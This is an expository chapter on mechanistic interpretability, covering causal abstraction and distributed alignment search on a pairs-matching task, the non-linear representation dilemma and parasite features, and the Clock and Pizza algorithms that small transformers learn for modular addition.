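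### Trained networks and tilted axes

In a hand-built network, the designer decides where each variable goes. *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (2020) builds in the three steps differently, by taking a network already trained to compare two objects and applying the same weights three times, once to each pair and once to the two results. When an ordinary network learns the task from examples, B1 and B2 need not end up in separate groups of units. According to Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, inspecting such a network's weights does not show whether it implements the algorithm.

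The difficulty already appears in a network with two hidden units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use one that computes "*x1* and *x2*", with 1 for true and 0 for false:

```
h1 = 0.94*x1 - 0.34*x2
h2 = 0.34*x1 + 0.94*x2
answer true if h1 + h2 - 1.8 > 0
```

The network's answers are all correct. Suppose we guess that h1 holds the first input and h2 the second. The activations of h1 and h2 are −0.34 and 0.94 on the base input 0, 1, and 0.60 and 1.28 on the source input 1, 1. If the guess is right, replacing h1's base activation with its source activation should make the network compute "true and true" and answer true. But the sum is then 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below the threshold of 1.8, so the network answers false.

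The guess fails because each unit holds a mixture of the two inputs. The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°, so the hidden layer contains the two inputs on axes tilted by that angle. Rotating the axes back gives new coordinates:

```
z1 = 0.94*h1 + 0.34*h2      (equals x1)
z2 = -0.34*h1 + 0.94*h2     (equals x2)
```

Swapping z1 instead of h1 gives the coordinates 1, 1. Rotating these back gives unit activations of 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, and the network answers true. The network does run the algorithm, but the algorithm's variables are directions in the layer's activity rather than individual units.

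### Distributed alignment search

In a trained network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Geiger, Wu and colleagues find it by gradient descent, the procedure used to train networks. They call this method distributed alignment search.

1. The researchers train a network and then freeze its weights. They write down a candidate algorithm and choose a layer to examine and the number of dimensions to give each variable.
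2. They prepare examples, each consisting of a base input, one or more source inputs, the variables to swap, and the answer the algorithm gives after the swap.
3. They run the network on the base and the sources up to the chosen layer, and multiply each resulting list of activations by a rotation matrix.
4. In the rotated coordinates, they replace the dimensions assigned to a variable in the base with those from the source. The remaining dimensions keep their base values.
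5. They rotate the result back into ordinary activations, let the network finish its forward pass, and measure how far its output is from the algorithm's answer.
6. They adjust the rotation matrix slightly to reduce the error, and repeat. The network and the algorithm do not change.

The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. Ordinary test accuracy is the special case in which the base and the source are the same input. A score of 1 means the two agree on every swap tested. Lower scores measure approximate abstraction, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues expect to be the normal case for complex tasks.

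The method searches for where the network represents an algorithm's variables, but researchers have to propose the algorithm themselves. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where". Researchers also have to set the number of dimensions by hand, although a later variant in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns it along with the rotation.

### What the search found

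Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a three-layer network on the pairs task, with each object represented as a random list of numbers. The network answered perfectly, including on objects it had not seen. They then tested three candidate algorithms, all of which solve the task. The first computes both equalities, as above. The second computes only the first equality and leaves the rest to the final step. The third carries forward the identity of the first object and leaves everything else to the final step. The table gives the range of scores over six combinations of layer width and number of dimensions, and guessing would score about 0.5.

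| Variables in the candidate algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 0.88–1.00 | 0.51–0.67 | 0.49–0.53 |
| First equality only | 0.85–0.99 | 0.54–0.65 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.49–0.52 | 0.52–0.55 | 0.50–0.52 |

With a learned rotation, the match for both equalities reached 1.00 in the first layer of a network with 16 units per layer. Without rotation, a brute-force search over groups of units in that layer found nothing better than 0.60. The search tried only groups of neighbouring units, so it did not rule out every possible grouping. Geiger, Wu and colleagues also replaced the learned rotation with the closest assignment of variables to whole units, which scored 0.73.

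By the second layer, the two equalities can no longer be swapped cleanly, perhaps because the network has already begun to combine them. The low scores for the first object's identity are just as informative, because they show that the test can reject an algorithm even if it gives the right answer on every input.

The scores warrant caution because they come from the same examples that the researchers used to fit the rotation, and each is the best of three attempts. A flexible search might find a fit by luck. But a search with the same freedom failed to fit the first object's identity, which counts against that explanation. A check on untrained networks with random weights, which answered at chance, also counts against it. The search could not raise the score in small untrained networks, though it could once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16 numbers of the input.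 Geiger, Wu and colleagues took this as reassurance that the method cannot create new behaviour out of random structure. It is reassuring for layers of 16 or 32 units, but much less so for large models, where the search has far more random structure to exploit.

The second experiment shows how a perfect score can mislead. Geiger, Wu and colleagues examined BERT, a 12-layer language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "A man is talking to someone in a car." Negation reverses the direction of implication, since people who are not playing sitars may still be playing other instruments. The proposed algorithm computes whether the first of the differing words implies the second and whether there is a negation, then reverses the first result if there is. In layer 9,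 the network matched the algorithm perfectly, with a score of 1.00.

They then used a second rotation to search the dimensions assigned to "the first word implies the second" for a part that held only the identity of a word, and found one that scored 0.97 to 0.98. So at that point the network was apparently storing the two words side by side and had not yet worked out the relation between them. Moving both words from one run to another also moves whatever relation holds between them, so the swaps came out right even though later layers still had to work out the relation. In the pairs network, the same check for the first object inside the first equality scored only 0.50 to 0.51, so those dimensions appear to hold whether the two objects are the same but not what the objects are. This supports the claim that the pairs network computes equality as a separate step. It also shows that the name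 given to a variable has to be tested separately from the swaps.

### Variables without units of their own

In the trained pairs network, the variables of the three-step algorithm are directions in the space of activations, and each unit contributes to several of them. If we looked for the variables only among individual units, the network would seem to lack the algorithm. A unit-level description could be correct about every unit and still leave out the variable "the first pair matches".

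A variable need not be a fixed direction either. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, that learned to repeat lists of symbols. These networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position in the list as the size of the vector in that direction, so no rotation separates the two. But they know of no pretrained large language model in which anyone has shown that an algorithm's variable has a non-linear form like this. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) gives a more general form of distributed alignment search, in which any learnable, invertible function can replace the rotation.

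More freedom in the translation makes a match easier to find but less meaningful. Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this with a second circuit for the pairs task. Its variable D1 records whether the first pair matches, and its variable D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. The output copies D2, and D1 affects nothing. Yet the second pair matches exactly when D1 equals D2, so a translation can compute B2 from D1 and D2 and recover the three-step algorithm. Intervening on B1 is complicated under this translation, because setting B1 to 0 requires holding D1 at 0 and also replacing the formula for D2 with one that depends only on the second pair.

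Many people would deny that this circuit runs the three-step algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to say it does, because the translation gives complete control over the circuit in the algorithm's terms. But they agree that the algorithm may not be a good explanation of how the circuit succeeds. Whether a network meets their definition therefore depends on which translations are allowed. Without any limit, almost any algorithm can be made to fit a network that solves the same task. A rotation is a simple translation, so the result for the trained pairs network is more convincing than the same score would be with an arbitrary function.

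### When a state represents something

We might naturally say that B2 represents the fact that the second pair matches. Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt three conditions for saying that an internal state represents a property: the state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property.

In the hand-built network, h3 and h4 together meet all three conditions. They are equal exactly when the second pair matches, and the output depends on whether they are equal. They can also be wrong. On the input 1, 0, 0, 1, forcing h4 to 0 puts the network in its state for a matching second pair, although the objects in that pair differ. The output is then 0.01, which means no, but the correct answer is yes.

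The first condition is the easiest to meet. The quantity *m* in the example from Méloux and colleagues met it perfectly, although the system did not use *m* to compute *y*. Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021) give a similar list for neuroscience, where experimenters commonly treat a correlation between neurons and a stimulus as proof of representation. Besides correlation, their list requires that the state affect behaviour and play its causal role exclusively. Unlike recordings alone, interchange interventions provide evidence that a system uses a state.

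It may be hard to say what does the representing in a trained network. For the rotated variables, it could be a region of the layer's activity space, such as all the patterns on one side of a dividing line. In the circuit with D1 and D2, it can't even be a region, so Geiger, Harding and Icard have to identify the representation with the operations that set B1 to one value or the other.

A network's own mistakes raise a further problem about misrepresentation. Suppose a network follows the three-step algorithm for every pair but one. The objects in that pair differ, but they put the network in its usual state for a matching pair, and it gives the wrong answer. The network seems to have misrepresented the pair as the same. But another algorithm, with a variable that means "the pair matches, or it is that one odd pair", fits the network perfectly, and under that algorithm the state is accurate.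 We can count the state as an error only if we prefer the three-step algorithm, which is simpler but fits slightly less well.

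## Many algorithms for one network: the problem of non-unique explanations

Philosophers were arguing about how loosely physical states can be matched to algorithms long before anyone looked for algorithms in trained networks. Hilary Putnam claimed in 1988 that any ordinary object, such as a rock, runs every finite automaton (a machine that steps through a limited set of states by fixed rules). In 1992 John Searle similarly claimed that a wall could be said to run a word-processing program.

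Suppose a traffic light goes from green to amber to red and back to green. A rock lying in the sun also passes through a series of physical states, r1, r2, r3 and r4. If we count r1 and r4 as "green", r2 as "amber" and r3 as "red", the rock has run the traffic light's program. With different labels, it would fit any other four-step program just as well.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a program also determines what would have happened in other circumstances. If the traffic light has a button for pedestrians, its program specifies what happens when someone presses it, even on a day when nobody does. The table for the rock covers only the one sequence that occurred. Chalmers also required that the program's state have several components, that a separate part of the object realize each one, and that these parts influence one another as the components do.

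Causal abstraction, which compares the effects of interventions on an algorithm and on a network, was meant to satisfy demands like these, and a rock would fail its tests. But in a trained network, the "part" that holds a variable may be a coordinate that appears only after someone has translated the activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that this allows a new triviality argument, which Geiger, Harding and Icard consider even stronger than the old one.

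### Why an unrestricted map fits every algorithm

The theorem concerns an algorithm and a network that solve the same task. It has five conditions:

1. The possible inputs form a countable set, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for texts and digital images.
2. Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
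4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the correct output on every input.

Under these conditions, there is an invertible alignment map that makes the network and the algorithm agree on every interchange intervention. The conditions are fairly mild. For instance, Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly meets the second condition, if we ignore rounding.

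The proof constructs the map. In the pairs task, for example, the algorithm computes B1 (whether the first pair matches) and B2 (whether the second pair matches), then checks whether B1 equals B2. Suppose a layer has three units. The map turns each input's activations into three new numbers, chosen so that no two inputs share a number in any position. Any one number then identifies the whole input. We can assign the first number to B1 and find B1's value by looking up which input has that number and checking whether that input's first two objects match. The second number gives B2 in the same way, and the third is not needed.

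With 1, 0, 0, 1 as the base and 0, 0, 1, 1 as the source, the algorithm answers "no" after B1 is swapped. In the network, the swap puts the source's first number into the base's code. No input produces this mixed code, so the proof is free to choose which activations it stands for, and it chooses some that make the network output "no". The third condition guarantees that such activations exist, and there are enough of them to give every mixed code its own.

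Under this map, the network does not need to compare B1 with B2, because whoever built the map worked out the algorithm's output for every swap and wrote it in. A different algorithm for the same task would have produced different entries but the same perfect score.

### Untrained networks that pass

Proving that a map exists does not show that anyone could find it, so Sutter, Minder and colleagues repeated the alignment search on the pairs task with three kinds of map. The simplest assigned whole units to variables. The next could rotate the layer first, as in the original experiments. The most flexible was a reversible neural network, which can compute non-linear functions.

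With rotations, the scores for the two equalities fell substantially by the third layer, much as Geiger, Wu and colleagues had found, but with the reversible network they were nearly perfect in every layer. So the evidence that the equalities are easiest to find early in the network depends on the kind of map. The most powerful maps also scored over 80% on networks with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

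The algorithm that carries forward the identity of the first object stayed near 50% accuracy with all three kinds of map, although the theorem covers it. When the researchers cut the training set from 1,280,000 examples to 1,000, the reversible network fitted those examples with over 99% accuracy. Apparently it could memorize the small set but lacked the capacity for the full one. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite the difficulty of learning such maps as a sign of how contrived they are. That is fair for this algorithm, but the same reversible networks learned maps for the two equalities quite well.

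Sutter, Minder and colleagues also ran experiments on language models, using indirect-object identification (IOI), the task of completing "John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first. If so, the algorithm answers with the second name, and otherwise with the first. They tested it on four models, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights, from Pythia, a family of models published with snapshots from throughout their training. Only the two largest ever learned the task.

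With a non-linear map, the algorithm matched untrained models of all four sizes with 100% accuracy. These models had random weights and could not do the task, so they did not meet the theorem's fifth condition. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% at every step from zero onward. A linear map came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model.

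When the map was trained on the smallest untrained model, the error stayed flat between about 4,000 and 6,000 steps and then dropped suddenly. Networks often show this pattern when they learn a task, but here only the map was learning.

### Every explanation of a small network

The problem has sources other than powerful maps. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* trained networks on simple logic functions and kept them small enough to list and test every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

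They tried both of the field's usual strategies. The first is to find a circuit and then interpret it, so they listed the network's sub-networks, kept those that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and looked for ways to read their units as logic gates. The second is to start with an algorithm and then locate it in the network, so they wrote down candidate algorithms and searched all groups of units for ones that matched an algorithm's variables on every interchange intervention.

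Neither strategy gave a unique answer. Many circuits had zero error, and a single circuit had many valid interpretations. Starting from algorithms instead, the researchers tested only two on the XOR network and found perfect implementations of both, each in several places. They used whole units, so the result doesn't depend on rotations or anything more flexible.

A tiny network shows how some of this comes about:

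```
h1 = max(0, a - b)
h2 = max(0, b - a)
h3 = max(0, a - b)
answer true if h1 + h2 + h3 > 0
```

Units h1 and h2 compute XOR by themselves, and so do h3 and h2, so there are two circuits. We can also read the first circuit in two ways. If a positive activation counts as true, h1 means "*a* and not *b*", h2 means "*b* and not *a*", and the output is true if either is true. If zero counts as true, h1 means "*b* or not *a*", h2 means "*a* or not *b*", and the output is true unless both are true.

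These ambiguities are fairly harmless, since one comes from a spare copy and the other from reversed labels. A match with two different algorithms is more serious, because each implies that the network computes different intermediate quantities. The researchers had also fixed the behaviour to be explained and the way of simplifying it, so the competing explanations were not just answers at different Marr levels. However, XOR has only four inputs, and so only sixteen pairs of base and source. A task with more inputs gives more chances to rule out a wrong algorithm, but the theorem shows that more inputs do not help if the map is unrestricted.

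Other researchers now take some of this ambiguity for granted. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that even one network and one algorithm may have several valid alignment maps between them.

### A variable that no part of the circuit holds

The second circuit for the pairs task, from Geiger, Harding and Icard, is small enough to show exactly what a non-linear map can add. D1 records whether the first pair matches, and D2 holds the final answer, which the output copies. The translation copies B1 from D1 and sets B2 to 1 if D1 equals D2 and to 0 otherwise. The reverse translation sets D2 to 1 if B1 equals B2 and to 0 otherwise.

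Here is the same swap of B1 as before:

| | Base | Source | Base with B1 from source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| D1, D2 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| B1, B2 after translation | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Output | 1 (yes) | 1 (yes) | 0 (no) |

The circuit passes this swap and every other one. But the 0 for D2 in the last column comes from the translation, which compared B1 with B2 and put the result where the output would copy it. The circuit never compares B1 with B2, although that is the last step of the algorithm, and no part of the circuit holds B2. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, agreement under interventions does not show where the system represents each variable.

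Geiger, Harding and Icard lean towards saying that the circuit runs the algorithm, because the translation gives control over the circuit, including the ability to change one variable without changing the others. It seems better to say that the circuit does not run the algorithm. Suppose the circuit had to learn to report whether the second pair matches. A system with B2 inside it could simply send B2 to the output, but the recoded circuit would need an extra comparison. The three-step description is useful for controlling the circuit as it stands, but it suggests that B2 is already available, so anyone who relied on it would expect the new task to be easier than it is.

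### Allowing only linear maps

The obvious remedy is to limit what the map can compute. If the map must be linear, the recoded circuit fails. Its output depends on D2 alone, and a linear map would make D2 the sum of one contribution from B1 and one from B2. This sum would have to be high when B1 and B2 are both 0 or both 1, and low when they differ. That is impossible, because the two high sums and the two low sums have the same total. A linear map can therefore succeed only if the network itself compares B1 and B2 in a later step.

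An experiment by Sutter, Minder and colleagues also supports this. They trained networks to use a known algorithm and checked whether the search would identify it. The task was to compute "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", where P, Q and R each record whether a pair of objects matches. One algorithm computes "P and Q" and "Q and R", then joins them with "or". The other computes Q and "P or R", then joins them with "and".

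| Algorithm the network was trained to use | Its score with a linear map | Rival's score with a linear map | Scores with a non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| "P and Q", "Q and R" | near 1.00 | about 0.75 | almost the same for both |
| Q, "P or R" | near 1.00 | about 0.65 | perfect for both |

The linear scores come from the second layer, where training had placed the variables. Linear maps identified the right algorithm both times, but non-linear maps could not distinguish the two algorithms.

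But some networks do store information non-linearly, like the recurrent networks that learned to repeat lists of symbols. A strict limit on the map can therefore hide a real algorithm, while a loose limit lets in false ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they recommend linear maps only where there is reason to think the features are linear.

One compromise would be to allow complex maps but penalize their complexity. In the largest Pythia model, maps of one or two layers became sufficient later in training, which suggests that training had put the variable into a form that was easier to map. Nobody knows how much accuracy should justify a given amount of complexity. Researchers never settled the same argument about probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations.

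Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can also find algorithms that a network does not implement. They imagine a language model that chooses "is" or "are" correctly, and add a unit that records the gender of the subject but has no outgoing connections. Suppose this unit, *g*, is −2 for "the man" and 2 for "the woman", and a direction *n* in the same layer controls the verb, with −1 giving "is" and 1 giving "are". Both subjects are singular, so (*g*, *n*) is (−2, −1) for "the man" and (2, −1) for "the woman".

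If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the new coordinates are proportional to *g* + *n* and *g* − *n*. Taking *g* + *n* from the woman's sentence and keeping *g* − *n* from the man's gives (0, 1), and the model writes "are". The rotation has combined a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that controls the output, so the model wrongly appears to make its verbs plural for women.

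Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They prove that an invertible linear map can always create one if two such directions exist and the inputs form clusters that are tight enough and far enough apart. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions. They also found the spurious link between gender and verbs in a real model, Pythia-1B. That link is harmless by itself because nobody would propose it as an explanation, but a parasite feature that resembles a sensible hypothesis could mislead researchers.

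### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

A second reply is to require that the map also work on inputs that were not used to fit it. The theorem does not guarantee this, since its map is in effect an enormous table. Geiger, Harding and Icard emphasize this reply most. If a child solves the pairs task with shapes and faces by the three-step algorithm, we should expect the child to also solve it with arrows pointing up or down, as long as the child can tell them apart. They also cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who found variables with linear maps and used them to predict how language models would behave on altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in a different currency.

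How well this reply works depends on how new the inputs are. In the main IOI experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain familiar names, and the untrained models still scored 100%. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues used entirely different names for fitting and testing, the non-linear map failed on the untrained 410-million-weight model, which exposed the false match. On the trained version, where a match is plausible, the non-linear map remained perfect and a linear map did reasonably well.

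Success on new inputs can show that a map is more than a memorized table, but two algorithms may both pass this test. Parasite features also worked on held-out examples, because the directions they join are properties of the whole layer and not of particular sentences. When the researchers trained a known algorithm into a network, the non-linear maps also fitted the rival algorithm on new data. XOR has no new inputs to try, because all four are already in the original test.

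### Whether the network uses the coding

We could also require the network itself to use the variables in the form the map gives them. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect an algorithm to predict new behaviour only if its variables are native to how the system works. The recoded circuit fails this requirement because nothing in it reads D1. The theorem's map also fails, because its mixed codes can stand for activations that no input ever produces.

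Sutter, Yao and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, uses a variable for carrying the one. The sum 27 + 64 has a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so replacing the first sum's carry value with the second's should change the model's answer from 91 to 81. Earlier searches with rotations had not found such a variable, but a slightly more flexible linear map, which could also stretch and skew two of the rotated coordinates, found one that changed the answers as predicted.

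Removing those two dimensions from the model's activity reduced accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions instead left it at about 99.1% on average. So the two dimensions could control the answer, but addition hardly depended on them. A plot of the two dimensions supports this, because the direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. The two corresponding directions could be lined up for a variable that the model does use, namely whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural.

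The evidence is strong but not decisive. Language models sometimes compensate for a removed component, so a small loss of accuracy does not prove that the component was unused. It is also hard to define when two directions operate independently in a network, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues offer only conditions that they think are usually sufficient. Even so, this reply addresses the central problem, which is that in all the false matches, the map supplies a connection that the network does not make in normal operation.

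### Accepting several explanations

The last reply is to stop expecting a single explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* describes the pragmatic position that an explanation only has to predict behaviour or let people control it. Philosophers of science often accept several explanations of the same phenomenon when they serve different purposes. If two algorithms make the same predictions about everything we want to know, the choice between them may not matter.

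The choice of explanation often does matter, though, because people go on to change the network. In the small XOR network above, one account places the computation in h1 and h2. It is correct about every input, but it wrongly suggests that deleting h1 would break the network. If h1 were deleted, h3 would take over. The other account, with h3 and h2, makes the same mistake about h3. Here the two accounts are incomplete descriptions of one mechanism, and we can combine them into a better explanation that mentions both h1 and its copy, h3.

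The untrained language models are a harder case for the pragmatist. The map to the IOI algorithm gives control, since an experimenter can use it to make a random network output either name. But the network cannot do the task, so the algorithm has no successful performance to explain.

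## Modular addition: reading an algorithm out of trained weights

In the pairs task, researchers first proposed an algorithm and then searched the network for it. The opposite approach is to study a trained network's weights and work out the algorithm from them. The best-known success of this approach is the analysis of a small transformer that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face. The transformer used a method that few people would have guessed.

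### The task

If it is 8 o'clock now, in six hours it will be 2. Mathematicians call this modular addition, write it as 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12), and count 12 as 0. Any whole number can take the place of 12.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a transformer trained to add modulo 113. It has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP units. It reads two numbers and an equals sign, then scores each of the 113 possible answers. It receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the input shows that 7 comes after 6.

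The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered those pairs perfectly, and after about 10,000 passes through them it also answered nearly all the others correctly. Memorizing the training pairs could not produce that result, so it must have learned a procedure that works for new pairs.

### The Clock algorithm

Nanda and colleagues found the first clue in the table of vectors that the network stores for the numbers 0 to 112. A Fourier transform of the table showed that only 6 of the 56 possible frequencies had any noticeable strength. The rest of the network used five of those six: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

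A wave of frequency *k* completes *k* cycles as the number runs from 0 to 113. Its cosine and sine are the coordinates of a point on a circle, so the network had in effect arranged the numbers around five circles. On the circle for frequency 14, adding 1 to a number moves it by about 45°.

The procedure that Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights is now known as the Clock:

```
for each k in 14, 35, 41, 42, 52, with w = 2πk/113:
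    look up cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb), sin(wb)
    C = cos(wa)*cos(wb) - sin(wa)*sin(wb)     (equals cos(w(a+b)))
    S = sin(wa)*cos(wb) + cos(wa)*sin(wb)     (equals sin(w(a+b)))
    for each answer c, add C*cos(wc) + S*sin(wc) to score[c]
return the c with the highest score
```

The formulas for C and S are the school formulas for the sum of two angles. The amount added to each score equals cos(w(a+b−c)), so apart from a weight for each frequency, the total is

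score(c) = Σ cos(w(a+b−c)), summed over the five frequencies.

Every cosine in this sum reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.

The right answer scores 1 at all five frequencies. One frequency would be enough in principle to identify it, but the margin over the closest wrong answers would be tiny. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. At frequency 35 it scores −0.990, so the two scores nearly cancel. An answer that is wrong by 16 scores above 0.96 at both frequencies, but well below zero at frequency 52.

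### The evidence for the Clock

The waves continue through the whole network. One attention head follows frequency 35, and the first of the 512 units follows frequency 42. When Nanda and colleagues broke the final scores down into waves in *a* and *b*, only 20 components had a noticeable size, and all belonged to the five frequencies. This pattern suggests the Clock, but many other procedures could use waves. The Clock also requires the network to compute C and S.

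The weights provide more specific evidence. A 113-by-512 table of weights converts the units' activity into scores, and a table built from ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies, reproduces it with an error below 0.55%. Each pattern is paired with one direction in the units' activity, and under the algorithm those directions should hold C and S. At frequency 41, the two largest components along the first direction were 44.8 cos(wa)cos(wb) and −44.8 sin(wa)sin(wb), which add up to 44.8 times C. Across the ten directions, C or S alone accounted for 93.2% to 98.2% of the variation. The formula for the total score accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

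The activity of many single units can also be described simply. For 433 of the 512 units, a formula using only sums and products of sines and cosines at one frequency explains more than 85% of the variation in activity. These units can therefore be grouped by frequency. The group for frequency 14, for example, has 44 units.

Finally, Nanda and colleagues replaced or removed parts of the network and recorded its loss, a measure of error that is zero when the network is fully confident in every right answer and about 4.7 when it guesses at random.

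| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 units with their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the units' activity | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

The network performs slightly better when everything outside the algorithm is removed, but removing the parts the algorithm uses makes it worse than guessing. These results show that this network depends on its ten directions, though the tests are not interchange interventions. Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, hardly seemed to need its carry variable.

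Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, gave similar results, with three or four frequencies each. One of them used 2, 9, 19 and 31. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), the random starting weights determine which frequencies a network uses. A list of one network's units would therefore be of little use for describing another, but the pseudocode fits all five once we change the list of frequencies.

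Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the algorithm used, they could test earlier versions of the network with only those frequencies, or without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network was memorizing. Over the next 8,000, its answers to the training pairs depended increasingly on the key frequencies, but its answers to new pairs were still poor. It then lost the memorized solution and suddenly succeeded on new pairs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* says researchers have demonstrated this kind of measurement most completely in this setting.

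Finding the algorithm required a good choice of variables. Networks that learn to multiply on a clock face seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested that they had no such tidy procedure. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, argues that this crowded spectrum results from listing the numbers in their usual order and does not indicate a different kind of algorithm. On a clock with 7 hours, each number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. For example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, which is 1.

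### The Pizza algorithm

The Clock has to multiply a quantity that depends on *a* by one that depends on *b*. An attention head can do this because the weight it computes from one number multiplies the information it carries from another. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar transformers to add mod 59, but removed this ability by fixing the attention so that every head gave both numbers equal weight. The heads could then only add the two vectors.

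The altered network still learned the task perfectly and still placed the numbers on circles. But its scores did not fit the Clock, and Zhong and colleagues worked out another algorithm, which they called the Pizza because it works inside the circle instead of on its edge:

```
for each key frequency k, with w = 2πk/59:
    m = the average of the points (cos wa, sin wa) and (cos wb, sin wb)
    d = m with its angle doubled and its length unchanged
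    for each answer c, add d · (cos wc, sin wc) to score[c]
return the c with the highest score
```

The dot stands for multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. The averaging step gives

m = cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

The second factor points in the direction of half the sum of the two angles. If the first factor is negative, *m* points the opposite way, so pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, some on each side. Doubling the angle turns half the sum into the full sum. It also brings the two sides of the line together, because directions 180° apart become 360° apart, which is the same direction. The score is then

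score(c) = Σ |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c)).

This is the Clock's score with an extra factor, which depends only on how far apart the two numbers are.

### Both algorithms by hand

An ordinary clock face has a single circle, on which each hour spans 30°. To compute 8 + 6, both algorithms start with 8 at 240°, the point (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 at 180°, the point (−1, 0).

The Clock adds the angles to get 420°, which is the same angle as 60°, or 2 o'clock. In coordinates, C is (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5 and S is (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87, so the point (C, S) is at 60°. The correct answer, 2, gets a score of 1, and the neighboring answers, 1 and 3, each get 0.87.

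The Pizza averages the two points to get (−0.75, −0.43), which is at 210° and 0.87 from the centre. Doubling 210° gives 420°, which is again 60°, or 2 o'clock. The Pizza's scores are the Clock's scores multiplied by 0.87.

| Sum | Angles | Clock's result | Pizza's average | Pizza's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 + 6 | 240°, 180° | 60°, length 1 | 210°, length 0.87 | 60°, length 0.87 |
| 2 + 0 | 60°, 0° | 60°, length 1 | 30°, length 0.87 | 60°, length 0.87 |
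| 9 + 3 | 270°, 90° | 0°, length 1 | length 0 | none |

The sums 8 + 6 and 2 + 0 have the same answer, but their averages point in opposite directions from the centre of the circle. Doubling the angle makes the directions the same. The Pizza algorithm fails on 9 + 3 because the two points are on opposite sides of the circle, so their average is the centre, which has no direction to double. Every possible answer then scores zero. The same happens with 8 + 2 and 7 + 1, although their answers are different.

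A network that uses the Pizza algorithm therefore needs several frequencies, so that numbers on opposite sides of one circle are closer together on another. The network Zhong and colleagues studied used frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Two numbers that differ by 26 are almost opposite on the first circle, where the average of their positions has a length of 0.03, but the lengths on the other two circles are 0.53 and 0.34. When the researchers kept only one circle, accuracy fell to 32.8%, and the network failed completely for certain differences between the numbers.

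Adding frequencies would not fix 9 + 3 on a twelve-hour clock, though, because every odd frequency also puts 9 and 3 on opposite sides, and every even one gives 0 and 6 the same score. The networks don't have this problem because their modulus, 59, is odd, so no two numbers are exactly opposite.

### Telling the two algorithms apart

Both algorithms answer every question correctly, given suitable frequencies, so Zhong and colleagues needed measures that look at more than accuracy. They proposed two.

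Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly an answer's score responds to a small change in the vector for *a* and to the same change in the vector for *b*. The similarity is averaged, and identical responses score 100%. The Pizza uses only the sum of the two vectors, so the responses should be identical. The Clock multiplies the two vectors together, so the responses usually differ. The network with fixed attention scored 99.37%, and one with ordinary attention scored 33.36%.

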